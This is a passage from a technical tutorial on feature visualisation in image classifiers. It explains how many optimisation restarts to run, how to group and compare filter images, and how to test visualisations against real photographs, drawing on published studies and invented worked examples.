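where d_lower comes from simulated cells that accept stripes in only one position and d_upper from simulated cells that accept them in any position. The real neurons spread continuously between these two extremes.

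For restarts, the lower reference point could instead be the distance between runs with the same starting noise and the same random choices, and the upper one could be the average distance between images of different filters. A value near 0 would then mean that new starting noise barely changes the image, and a value near 1 would mean that runs on one filter differ as much as runs on different filters.

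Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between the diversity indices from their two models. This leaves most of the variation unexplained, although they call it high. How much a neuron's images vary evidently depends a good deal on the model as well as on the neuron.

### Feeding each image to the other filters

Erhan and colleagues also checked whether each image was specific to its unit. They fed the best image for each unit to all the units and arranged the activations in a grid, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. They then normalised the columns so that units that respond to almost everything wouldn't dominate. The diagonal, which holds each unit's response to its own image, stood out clearly, and they concluded that the patterns were mostly specific to one unit.

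Here is a small example with invented activations.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image for A | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| Image for B | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Image for C | 2 | 1 | 60 |

The image for A activates filter C more strongly than filter A, but only because C produces large numbers in general. Dividing each column by its highest value turns the first row into 1.00, 0.20 and 0.50, and every entry on the diagonal becomes 1.

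Ding et al. showed one mouse the preferred images of 61 of its neurons, and the neurons responded more strongly to their own images than to the others (P < 0.0001). Willeke et al. found the same for 55 macaque neurons. Each neuron also responded more strongly to its own image than to photographs that the model had picked to excite it.

Checking for a strong diagonal is a meaningful test in living neurons, because the images come from a model that could be wrong about the brain. A strong diagonal is much less surprising in an artificial network, because gradient ascent directly raised the activations on it. Even images that look like noise to a person can therefore produce a strong diagonal.

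The check also needs only one image per filter, so it can't show that runs agree. A filter with ten facets would pass with an image of any one of them. A strong diagonal doesn't rule out strong responses to patterns outside the grid, either.

If another filter's image activates filter A more than A's own image does, the run for A stopped at a poor maximum. If the images for A and B activate both filters strongly, the two filters may be near-duplicates. Pairs with one image from each filter will then be similar, which lowers P for both filters even if the runs on each agree perfectly.

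With several runs per filter, each row of the grid also describes how the whole layer responds to one image, so you can compare two runs by the cosine similarity of their rows after leaving out the target filter's column. For example, if two runs on filter A activate filters A to D at (10, 3, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 3, 0), the cosine similarity of the full rows is 0.92, almost entirely because both images activate A. Without A's column it is 0, since one image also activates B and the other C.

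### Grouping the runs into distinct images

Images arranged in very different ways can have the same average similarity. Suppose six images lie on a circular ridge, 60° apart. The average angle between two of them is 108°. If three images instead sit at one point and three at the opposite point, the average is also 108°. The smallest angle distinguishes the two arrangements, since it is 60° in the first and zero in the second. Cadena and colleagues used the smallest distance in their method for much the same reason.

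Grouping similar runs makes the differences between them easier to see. The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) mentions studies that generated hundreds of images by maximising class outputs, then clustered them to see how variations in the algorithm affected the result. For ten runs, it is enough to choose a similarity cut-off and put runs in the same group only if every pair in the group is at least that similar.

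These are invented similarities for six runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.92 | | | | |
| Run 3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | | | |
| Run 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 | | |
| Run 5 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.88 | |
| Run 6 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, only runs 1 and 2 belong together, which makes five groups. Any cut-off from 0.56 to 0.81 gives three groups (runs 1 to 3, runs 4 and 5, and run 6), and any from 0.29 to 0.55 gives two. At 0.25, all six runs form one group. The similarities alone therefore don't determine the number of groups.

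The different-filter pairs can help to set a minimum cut-off. If 5% of them have a similarity above 0.5, a cut-off below 0.5 would start to group images that are no more alike than many of these pairs. Above that minimum the choice is partly subjective, so the number of groups should always appear with the cut-off and the similarity measure.

For images along a ridge, no cut-off gives a natural number of groups. For example, ten images might show a head turned from 0° to 90° in steps of 10°, with two images counted as matching if they are at most 30° apart. Requiring every pair in a group to match gives at least three groups, while letting an image join if it matches any one member puts all ten in a single group. When the two rules give different counts, describing a continuous range is more accurate than reporting a count.

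Two people can check the grouping by each sorting the images without seeing the activations, the similarity scores or each other's answers. Mixing in images of other filters also helps, because people who know that all the images come from one filter tend to look for a common theme.

To compare the two sortings, go through all 45 pairs of the filter's ten images and note whether each person put the pair together. Suppose one person makes two groups of five, and the other splits one of those groups into three and two. They agree on 39 of the 45 pairs, or 87%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because each of them separates more pairs than they join. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

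kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The first person joined 20 pairs and the second joined 14, so the chance agreement is (20/45 × 14/45) + (25/45 × 31/45) = 0.52, and kappa is 0.72. The disagreement comes entirely from one group of five images. Looking at them again would show whether the second person split the group over a real difference, such as the direction a head is facing, or over a detail of the background.

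## How many restarts to make

Many published filter images come from a single run. *SALVE* (2025), for example, describes a procedure with one random start for each feature of an image classifier. Olah and colleagues warn that optimisation generally gives "just one extremely positive example" of what a filter responds to.

Most researchers who repeat their runs make ten or fewer. Erhan and colleagues made nine runs for each unit, Gildenblat made ten for each filter of the face detector, and Bladon and Bent made five for each brain region. The software tool by Yosinski and colleagues displays nine synthetic images for each filter. Willeke and colleagues are an exception, with 50 starts per neuron.

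Of these, only Bladon and Bent explain their number of restarts. They ran everything on one consumer graphics card and capped them at five "for budget reasons". They also call five small for formal statistics. Carloni doesn't explain why he made six runs.

### What a given number of runs can find

Suppose a share p of all random starts lead to one kind of image, such as one facet. A single run misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all miss it with probability

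(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10% of starts reach a certain kind of image, ten runs will all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Finding it with 95% certainty takes 29 runs, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05. It takes 59 runs if 5% of starts reach that kind, and 299 if 1% do. If a small fraction p of starts reach it, the number of runs needed is roughly 3/p.

The table applies the formula to the counts in use.

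| Source | Runs | Smallest share of starts found with 95% certainty | Chance of missing a 10% kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SALVE* | 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Bladon and Bent | 5 | 45% | 59% |
| Erhan and colleagues | 9 | 28% | 39% |
| Gildenblat | 10 | 26% | 35% |
| Willeke et al., before dropping weak runs | 50 | 6% | 0.5% |

Carloni's six runs are missing from the table because they all began from the same noise image.

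The same numbers limit what you can conclude when runs agree. Bladon and Bent report that the general character of the images was stable across all five seeds for every brain region. If 20% of starts led to a quite different kind of image, there would still be a 33% chance that none of the five runs produced it.

Finding every facet of a filter takes more runs than finding any particular one. Suppose a filter has five facets and 20% of the starts lead to each. Ten runs have an 89% chance of finding any given facet, but only a 52% chance of finding all five. Raising that chance to 95% takes 21 runs.

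The share p depends on the procedure as well as the filter, so changing the step size or image coordinates can alter it. A kind with a small p can still be important, because a maximum with a high activation can have a small basin of attraction. If a pattern has no maximum of its own, its p is zero.

The problem is easier if you only want to find the highest activation. Each of n + 1 independent runs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that one more run beats the first n is 1/(n + 1). Erhan and colleagues made nine runs, so a tenth would have had a 10% chance of beating the image they kept, though perhaps only slightly. *Sequential stopping rules for the multistart algorithm in global optimisation* (Betrò and Schoen, 1987) develops a more refined rule from a statistical model of the heights of the maxima found so far. Because such a rule uses the heights, you don't have to decide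 which images count as the same.

### Estimating how many kinds are left

Nobody knows p in advance. *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* (Boender and Rinnooy Kan, 1987) estimates the number of undiscovered maxima from how often runs reach the same maximum. It treats each run as a draw from an unknown number of maxima, each with a fixed but unknown probability of being reached.

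They assume that, before the first run, every number of maxima is equally likely and that, for a given number, every way of dividing the starts among the maxima is equally likely. With two maxima, a 99-to-1 split is therefore as likely as an even one.

Suppose ten runs all give the same image. If the filter has one maximum, this was certain to happen. If it has two, the probability is 2/11, or 18%, averaged over all possible splits. With three maxima it is 4.5%, and with four 1.4%. Dividing each term by the sum of the whole series, 1.25, gives the probability of each number of maxima after the ten runs, which is 80% for one, 15% for two, 4% for three and about 1% for four. The average number of maxima is 1.3.

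For N runs with W distinct results, the general formulas are

expected total number = W(N − 1) / (N − W − 2)

chance that the next run is new = W(W + 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The first formula applies only when there are at least three more runs than distinct results. The probability that the runs have produced every possible result is the product of (N − 1 − i)/(N − 1 + i) for i from 1 to W.

| Runs | Distinct results | Expected total | Chance that all are found | Chance that the next run is new |
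|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 | 80% | 2% |
| 10 | 3 | 5.4 | 25% | 13% |
| 30 | 3 | 3.5 | 66% | 1% |

The estimate of 5.4 in the second row is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The most probable number is still three, but a long tail of larger numbers raises the average.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan turn these estimates into rules for when to stop. One rule is to stop when the expected total number of maxima rounds to the number already found. Another is to stop when the maxima found so far account for a chosen share of the starts. If that share is 95%, the next run has at most a 5% chance of finding a new maximum. The two rules require very different numbers of runs.

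| Distinct results | Runs until the expected total rounds to that number | Runs until the chance of a new result is at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 16 |
| 5 | 68 | 25 |
| 10 | 233 | 48 |

For filter images, the second rule is usually more practical, because the first can require hundreds of runs to rule out a maximum that very few starts reach.

They also developed rules that weigh the computation needed for another run against the harm of missing a minimum, and tested four of these on seven standard functions with two to ten minima. (The statistics are the same for minimising as for maximising.) The total number of runs had to roughly double for each further minimum found. On the function with ten minima, only the rule that penalises any omission ran long enough, and it then continued for twice as long as necessary. The tests give little indication of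 how many maxima to expect for a filter, because these functions have at most six variables and an image has many thousands.

The estimates can be too optimistic when one kind of image dominates. If 90% of starts lead to one kind and 10% to another, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all show the first kind. The formula then gives a 2% chance that the next run will show a new kind, but the true chance is 10%. The formulas also ignore how often each result appeared. Ten runs that split 8, 1 and 1 get the same estimate as ten that split 4, 3 and 3, even though the two results that appeared only once in the first set suggest that other rare ones are still missing.

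The estimate also depends on the cut-off used to group the runs. For the six runs in the earlier grouping example, the expected total is 15 at a cut-off of 0.6 and 5 at 0.5. It is worth computing the estimate at two or three reasonable cut-offs before relying on it.

The method fails on a ridge. If each of ten runs gives a different pose, W equals N, the expected total is −45, and the chance that the next run gives a new image is above 1. The formulas assume a limited number of separate maxima that runs can hit repeatedly, and a continuous range has none. A looser cut-off makes some runs match and produces a usable number, but that number mostly reflects the width of the groups. More runs could keep producing "new" images, but these would show only that the filter responds similarly across these poses.

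### Making the images differ on purpose

Like Cadena and colleagues, Olah and colleagues optimise several images together and reward them for being different. They call the reward a diversity term. For each image, they first compute a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of filters in a layer:

G(i, j) = sum over positions of (activation of filter i) × (activation of filter j).

An entry is large when the two filters are strongly active at the same positions. They then write each table as one long list of numbers and compute

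C = − sum over pairs of images a, b of (Gₐ · G_b) / (|Gₐ| × |G_b|).

This is minus the total cosine similarity of the lists. The program maximises C together with the activations, and a weight sets how much variety counts.

The term encourages new combinations of features but not new positions, as a layer with two filters and two positions shows. In image 1, both filters have an activation of 1 at the left position and 0 at the right, so all four entries of the Gram matrix G are 1. In image 2, both have an activation of 0 at the left and 1 at the right, which gives an identical Gram matrix and a similarity of 1. In image 3, one filter is active only on the left and the other only on the right. The two entries of G that pair different filters are then 0, and the similarity to image 1 falls to 0.71. The distance used by Cadena and colleagues is more suitable for finding out whether a filter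 tolerates shifts, because it compares activations at matching positions.

Their objection to average distances also applies here, because C adds up the similarities of all the pairs. Suppose the lists for four images can spread over 90°. Spacing them evenly gives similarities that total 3.6 over the six pairs. Placing two at each end gives only 2, so the term favors two pairs of duplicates over four different images.

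A diversity term can correct a wrong impression of what a filter detects. For one filter in GoogLeNet, ordinary optimisation produced eyes and only downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Olah and colleagues concluded that the filter mostly responds to fur texture. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

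They also report that the term's pressure for images to differ can add unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. For example, with a filter that responds to balls, one might want footballs clearly separated from golf and tennis balls, but the term doesn't divide them like that. They say they don't yet understand much about the benefits of different versions of the term.

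An eye in one of these images could therefore come from the filter or from the term. To check, you can paint over the eye in a neutral colour and measure the activation again. If the activation hardly falls, it probably doesn't depend on the eye. It is also sensible to report each image's activation as a share of the highest activation from ordinary runs, because the term can increase variety at the expense of activation.

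Starting from real images is another way to increase variety. It can reach facets that random noise rarely leads to, as long as the photographs contain them. Nguyen and colleagues started from clustered averages and found that averages of 15 photographs worked better than a single photograph or averages of 50, 100 or 200. Olah and colleagues say that this approach had limited success, but also note that methods based on photographs can separate facets more naturally than the diversity term.

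Diverse batches and clustered starts don't replace ordinary restarts. The images in a diverse batch influence one another, and clustered starts are chosen to differ, so you can't estimate how common each kind of result is by counting the distinct ones, or apply the formulas of Boender and Rinnooy Kan. Ordinary restarts are best for measuring how repeatable the procedure is, and a diverse batch is better for finding how much an image can change while the activation stays high. When all the restarts for a filter give similar images, a diverse batch is a more informative next step than ten more restarts.

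### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed total number of steps, more runs mean shorter runs. The next table shows five ways to divide 10,240 steps on one filter. The activations come from the invented example for the doubling test and are given as a share of the value at 2,048 steps.

| Steps per run | Runs | Activation reached | Smallest share of starts found with 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
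| 128 | 80 | 42% | 4% |
| 256 | 40 | 75% | 7% |
| 512 | 20 | 94% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 99% | 26% |
| 2,048 | 5 | 100% | 45% |

In the last row, half of the steps produce a gain of only 1%. The first row has many runs, but they are probably too short to compare reliably. About 512 steps seems reasonable here.

A better option is to make several short runs first and then continue only some of them. Computer scientists have tested a version of this on other problems under the name bet-and-run, where the program spends the rest of its budget on the best short run. *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy for Speeding Up Traveling Salesperson* (2016) compares ways of dividing the time on problems such as finding a short route through many cities. Making a few short runs and continuing the best one did better on average than making a single run or dividing the time equally among independent runs. For one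 route problem with a small budget, four to ten short runs worked best. According to *An Improved Generic Bet-and-run Strategy for Speeding Up Stochastic Local Search* (2018), the best strategy in earlier work used 40 short runs of 1% of the budget each and spent the remaining 60% on the best one.

These results don't transfer directly to filter images. The searches needed only one good solution, so discarding the other runs did no harm. When the restarts are meant to find different facets, discarding those runs would lose the facets. The strategy therefore needs to group the short runs by similarity and continue the best run from each group.

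With 10,240 steps, you could make 14 runs of 512 steps each. If the results form two groups, the remaining 3,072 steps are enough to finish one run from each group, at 2,048 steps. The 14 runs give you a 95% chance of finding any given kind of image that at least 19% of starts reach. Five full-length runs would use the same total number of steps, but would give you that chance only for kinds that more than 45% of starts reach.

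Early activation can be a poor guide to which run to continue. A run with an activation of 6 after 128 steps may level off at 7, while one with an activation of 4 may reach 10. *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms* (György, 2014) describes strategies that repeatedly estimate how much each run could still improve and give more steps to the runs that could end up best. For filter images, it may be enough to check on a few test filters whether the groups and the ranking at 512 steps stay the same at 2,048.

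### A procedure for a whole layer

The budget also has to cover many filters, and giving each the same number of runs wastes steps on filters whose runs agree. A few runs on every filter can show which filters are worth more runs.

1. Fix the settings and choose the number of steps with the doubling test.
2. Make five runs on every filter, each from new starting noise.
3. Group the images of each filter with one similarity measure and one cut-off for the whole layer.
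4. Where the five runs disagree, add five runs at a time. Stop when the chance that the next run is new falls to 5%, or after 25 runs.
5. If eight or more of the first ten images are distinct, stop early. Check for a ridge, or for runs that haven't converged, and use a diverse batch to see the range.
6. Take a random sample of the filters whose five runs agreed, and bring them to 25 runs as well.
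7. Continue the best run from each group until it has clearly levelled off.

Point 6 matters because five runs can all produce the same kind of image by chance, even when the filter has more than one kind. If a filter has two kinds and each start is equally likely to lead to either, all five runs show the same kind 6% of the time. This rises to 33% with an 80-to-20 split and 59% with a 90-to-10 split.

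For a layer of 512 filters, ten runs per filter would take 5,120 runs. Starting with five per filter uses half of these and leaves 2,560. Suppose the five runs disagree for 102 filters. Bringing each of those filters to 25 runs takes at most 2,040 more, and the remaining 520 are enough to do the same for 26 filters whose runs agreed. If three of those 26 then show a second kind of image, about 47 of the 410 filters whose first five runs agreed probably have one too. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be less than half or more than double that.

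## Testing filter images against real photographs

Agreement among ten runs shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence about the filter itself, because all ten runs maximised the same objective under the same constraints. If the constraints add something to one picture, they will probably add it to the other nine, which raises the agreement score.

For example, if a generative model nearly always produces smiling faces, every run may end with a smile even when the filter doesn't respond to the mouth. Comparing the runs with images made for other filters would reveal this artefact, because those faces would be smiling too. The comparison wouldn't reveal an artefact that appears for only one filter.

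### Celebrity faces

Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, found such an artefact in a network trained on celebrity faces. They took a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The retrained network predicted 90% of the labels correctly on average.

They then made two kinds of picture for filters near the end of the network. For one kind, they used the Fourier coordinates of the 2017 recipe. For the other, they used StyleGAN2, a generator of photorealistic faces, and maximised

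a(G(w)) − λ × |w − ŵ|²,

where w is StyleGAN2's code for the face G(w), and ŵ is the average code. A larger λ keeps the face closer to the average.

The two pictures of a filter often seemed to show the same person, or at least shared unusual facial features. This is better evidence than agreement between restarts, because the two methods have different constraints. But Szabó and colleagues judged the likeness by eye. A stricter test would be to shuffle the pictures and see whether people can pair them correctly.

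Repeated StyleGAN2 runs on one filter also gave similar faces. However, every run started from the average code, and the only randomness came from noise that StyleGAN2 takes as an extra input, which the program redrew at each step. Szabó and colleagues point out that such runs give only a limited view of the different local maxima. These runs are closer to repeats from one starting image than to real restarts.

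Comparing the filter images with real photographs also convinced them that a trait, such as the person's gender, can appear in many runs and still be an artefact of the optimisation.

They don't explain how this happens, but the formula suggests one way. Suppose that moving the code in a certain direction makes the face more masculine, and that each unit of movement raises the activation by s. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so the run settles where the two slopes balance, at a distance of

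s / (2λ)

from the average face. With s = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the distance is 0.1, and the face hardly changes. With λ = 0.001, the distance is 10, and every run may show an unmistakable man even though gender has little effect on the activation. This fits another of their observations, that smaller values of λ gave caricatures with exaggerated features.

Szabó and colleagues also damaged a filter on purpose. They reversed the signs of its largest weights one by one and made a new picture after each change. Most changes made little difference, but after enough of them the program could no longer move away from the average face. The final picture was therefore still a face, and someone who saw only that picture could easily conclude that the filter detects faces.

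They didn't compare the filters' activations on photographs of men and women. If one method produces a picture of a man and the other a picture of a woman for the same filter, at least one picture is misleading about gender, but we can't tell which from the pictures alone.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its filter images change completely while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same. They then examined whether filter images and photographs activate the same filters in the layers before the target in an ordinary network.

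They used the class outputs of GoogLeNet because we know what each one should detect. A good picture for "cat" should activate roughly the same filters in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They picked ten classes at random and made ten images for each with the 2017 method, using Lucent and its default of 512 steps. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

For each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images caused. This measure is high when the same entries are strong and the same entries are weak in both lists. They averaged it over three kinds of pair:

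- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a filter image of the same class

They put the result for filter images on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes:

normalised similarity = (s_filter − s_different) / (s_same − s_different).

For example, if photographs of the same class had a correlation of 0.30, photographs of different classes 0.20 and filter images 0.22, the normalised similarity would be 0.2.

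The normalised similarity was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the layers. A picture made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity increased in the last third of the layers. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a filter image may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges and colours. But the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a useful image should resemble the real parts. They conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

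Filter images might fail the comparison only because they look unusual, as any unusual image would. The comparison was therefore repeated with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains none of the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class from these collections were still far more similar to each other than filter images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary differences between collections of photographs therefore can't explain the result, though filter images may be much more unusual than any of these photographs.

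The layout of the images may explain some of the gap. In the largest layer, each list contained 802,816 values, one for every filter at every position, so an eye in the top left corner didn't match an eye in the middle. Images that maximise a class score often contain scattered fragments, while photographs tend to show the object near the centre. Averaging each filter's map before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

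The study also covers only class outputs, one network and one way of making the images. A hidden filter has no class to draw photographs from, but you could use those that activate it most. Geirhos and colleagues suggest running their check on every new method, but add that passing it wouldn't prove a method trustworthy.

### What the highest and lowest images can guarantee

Even a perfect filter image leaves a lot open. Take an image of two pixels, left and right, with values from 0 (dark) to 1 (light), and two filters:

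A = 0.1 + 0.9 × left − 0.1 × right

B = 0.9 + 0.1 × left − 0.9 × right.

Filters A and B both have their highest activation, 1, when the left pixel is light and the right one is dark, and their lowest, 0, when the left pixel is dark and the right one is light. Someone who knows only these two images and their activations can't tell the filters apart. But when both pixels are light, A has an activation of 0.9 and B has 0.1, so any single prediction for that image is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

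Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that someone knows the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and wants to predict the activation for any other image. Always guessing the midpoint of the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. For many kinds of function, no other rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule and any filter, some function of the same kind has the same two extreme images and activations, but the rule's prediction for it is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

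They also considered the more modest aim of predicting only whether an image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

| What you know about the filter's function | Is the prediction guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No |
| It consists of flat or sloping pieces without curves | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No |
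| It is convex, so it curves upwards like a bowl | No |
| There is a known limit on how steeply it can change | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The result depends on how you limit the images. The example above limits each pixel to its own range. If you instead limit the length of the whole image, as in the earlier worked example, the best image for a weighted sum is a scaled copy of the weights, which reveals the filter completely. Geirhos and colleagues mention this exception and note that a penalty on the image could have a similar effect. This guarantee doesn't extend to a deep filter, because a deep filter isn't a weighted sum of the pixels.

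The theorem covers the worst case, in which a rule must be right for every possible image, including noise that no camera would record, and the training data can be anything. Networks trained on real photographs may rarely contain the troublesome functions. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

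More restarts don't remove the difficulty, because two functions can share ten maxima and still behave quite differently elsewhere. The photographs with the highest activation have the same limitation, so a test also needs photographs from the middle of the activation range.

### How well people predict activations

Filter images help people predict activations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet filter and nine that activated it very weakly. They then showed them two new photographs, one from each end of the filter's activation range, and asked which one activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

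Ten people with experience of convolutional networks did this for 45 filters. They were right 82% of the time with filter images made by the 2017 method and 92% of the time with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 80 filters and 23 people, the 13 people without such experience did about as well as the others. In the first experiment, filters hand-picked for their clear images gave slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

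Photographs had an advantage in this task because the test images were photographs too. Someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs can pick out the tenth without knowing whether the filter responds to ears or to fur. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to natural images. That justifies the choice of test images, but it doesn't show that the participants knew which part of a photograph the filter responded to.

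In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a filter and made two copies, each with a greyish square covering 40% of the width and height. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

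Each participant saw one type of reference image, or none, and answered questions about 18 filters. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited the participants online and kept the results of 50 people for each condition.

| Study and task | No reference images | Filter images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment, nine high and nine low images | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
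| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, nine high and nine low images | – | 72% | 91% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, one high image | – | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs, nine high images | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Photographs no longer did better than filter images, and both helped only a little. Combining the two didn't help more, nor did blurring all but the most important patch of each photograph. Simple rules that used no reference images came close to these results. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible was correct 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy where the square hid the less varied area.

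Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the participants' low scores, since two of the researchers who had designed the experiment did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. The square may have been too crude, because its fixed size and shape often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered. Accuracy also varied a lot between filters. It was close to chance or just above it for most of them, but a few were easy.

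The weak result for filter images may be partly due to the 2017 method, since MACO images helped people more in a similar test by Fel and colleagues. The two studies in the table used only GoogLeNet, so their accuracies may not hold for newer networks.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a property that makes some filters easier for people to predict. They took human results for 84 GoogLeNet filters from a later study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, and ran gradient ascent from the 20 photographs that activated each filter most. People did better on filters for which the gradient changed direction less over the first steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and another measure of the path's straightness had no relationship to the human results. They call the evidence preliminary.

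### Testing a hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues recommend filter images for "exploratory but not for confirmatory use cases", and always together with other methods such as photographs. Some people who rely on the images take a similar view. Olah and colleagues describe the method as one of several building blocks and say it won't give a satisfactory understanding on its own. Szabó and colleagues used it to collect observations, but they warn that people tend to make up stories when pictures are ambiguous, and say that claims about a network need a quantitative follow-up.

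A filter image is therefore a good source of hypotheses, which you can test as follows.

1. Write down what you think the filter responds to, and at least one other explanation of the same images.
2. Collect photographs with and without the feature. Don't use any that helped you form the hypothesis.
3. Record the filter's activation for each photograph.
4. Compute how often a photograph with the feature activates the filter more than one without it.
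5. Rank a large, general collection of photographs by activation, and look at the strongest and the middling ones.
6. In some photographs with a high activation, cover the feature and measure again.

Suppose the filter images show cows in a field. The filter may respond to cows or to grass. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, even a filter that responds to grass may get a convincing picture of a cow on grass. Geirhos and colleagues use a similar case to explain why their own check isn't sufficient. Distinguishing the two explanations requires photographs that show cows or grass separately, so the test uses four groups: cows on grass, cows without grass, grass without cows, and neither. The average activations below are invented.

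| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| No cow | 8.7 | 1.9 |

Adding a cow raises the activation by 0.4, and adding grass raises it by 6.8. The filter responds to grass, or to something that comes with it.

An ordinary collection of photographs would have hidden this. If 90% of the cows in it stand on grass and 10% of the other photographs contain grass, the average activation is 8.4 for photographs with a cow and 2.6 for those without. Someone who compared only these two groups would conclude that the filter detects cows.

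The same design works for the gender of a face. If the filter images show men with short hair, the four groups are men and women with short and long hair. To test Gildenblat's idea that different runs showed the same face in different poses, you would need photographs of many people, each in several poses. If he is right, the activation should vary more from person to person than from pose to pose.

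The feature should be about as large in the test photographs as it is in the filter images. For example, a filter in layer 6 of the dlib face detector covers a patch 125 pixels wide, so it never covers the whole face in a photograph where the face is 400 pixels wide. The photographs also need to be preprocessed in the same way as the network's training images. For small features, the highest value in the activation map is often a better measure than the average.

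The share in point 4 works like the probability P in the comparison of runs, so 50% means the feature makes no difference to the ranking. With 50 photographs in each group, an estimate of 80% is uncertain by roughly 9 percentage points either way. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish a strong preference from none, but not to rank two good hypotheses.

### The strongest and the middling photographs

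A high activation may not indicate the feature, even when the groups differ clearly. Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs includes 1,000 with a dog's face, and 90% of those but only 5% of the others produce an activation above some threshold. Then 900 photographs with a dog's face and 2,450 without one are above the threshold, so only 27% of the photographs above it contain a dog's face. Finding this out requires selecting photographs by their activation and checking what they show.

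Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs this way for each filter, by mean activation over the map. The 20 or so strongest are the obvious ones to look at first. If they don't contain the feature from the filter images, the hypothesis is probably wrong or incomplete. Finding the feature doesn't rule out other explanations, because the strongest photographs often have several things in common.

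You can tell these explanations apart by looking at photographs in the middle of the activation range. Borowski and colleagues note that looking only at extremes can miss a feature that reaches, for example, 70% of the highest activation. You could take 50 random photographs with activations between 40% and 70% of the highest. If the photographs with the highest activations all show furry dogs' faces, while those in the middle show cats, fur coats and carpets, the filter probably responds to fur, and dogs' faces happen to show a lot of it.

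Ideally, the person who describes these photographs doesn't know their activations. Mixing in photographs with low activations also helps, since it shows how common the feature is in general. Finding fur in 60% of the photographs with middling activations means little if 55% of those with low activations also contain it.

You can also compare the filter image's activation with the photographs' activations. Geirhos and colleagues report that filter images usually give much higher activations than photographs, whereas Görgün and colleagues found that most of their MACO and 2017-style images gave lower ones. A filter image with a far higher activation than every photograph may contain patterns that no photograph has. If its activation is far lower than those of the best photographs, the run failed to find something that activates the filter more.

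Point 6 also needs a control measurement with a same-sized square over another part of the picture, because any square can lower the activation by adding edges or hiding detail. If the activation falls from 10 to 3 with the feature covered, but only from 10 to 9 with the other part covered, the feature probably contributes most of the response.

### An automated version

Testing hundreds of filters by hand is slow. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates a related test for the next-to-last layer of image classifiers. Its hypotheses come from photographs instead of filter images, but the last part of the method would work with hypotheses from either source.

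The program first selects filters that respond much more strongly to a few photographs than to most, keeping a filter if its 99th-percentile activation is more than 10 times its median activation. For each filter it keeps, it takes the 20 photographs with the highest activation, crops them to the region where the filter responds most, and groups similar crops. For each group, CLIP picks the two best-matching descriptions from a fixed list.

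The program tests a description by having an image generator draw a set of new pictures from it. Ji and colleagues call the share of these pictures that activate the filter more strongly than 99% of the photographs do the activation rate. For one filter in the classifier ResNet-18, the description "small round beards" had an activation rate of 26% and "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98%, so the program rejected "small round beards".

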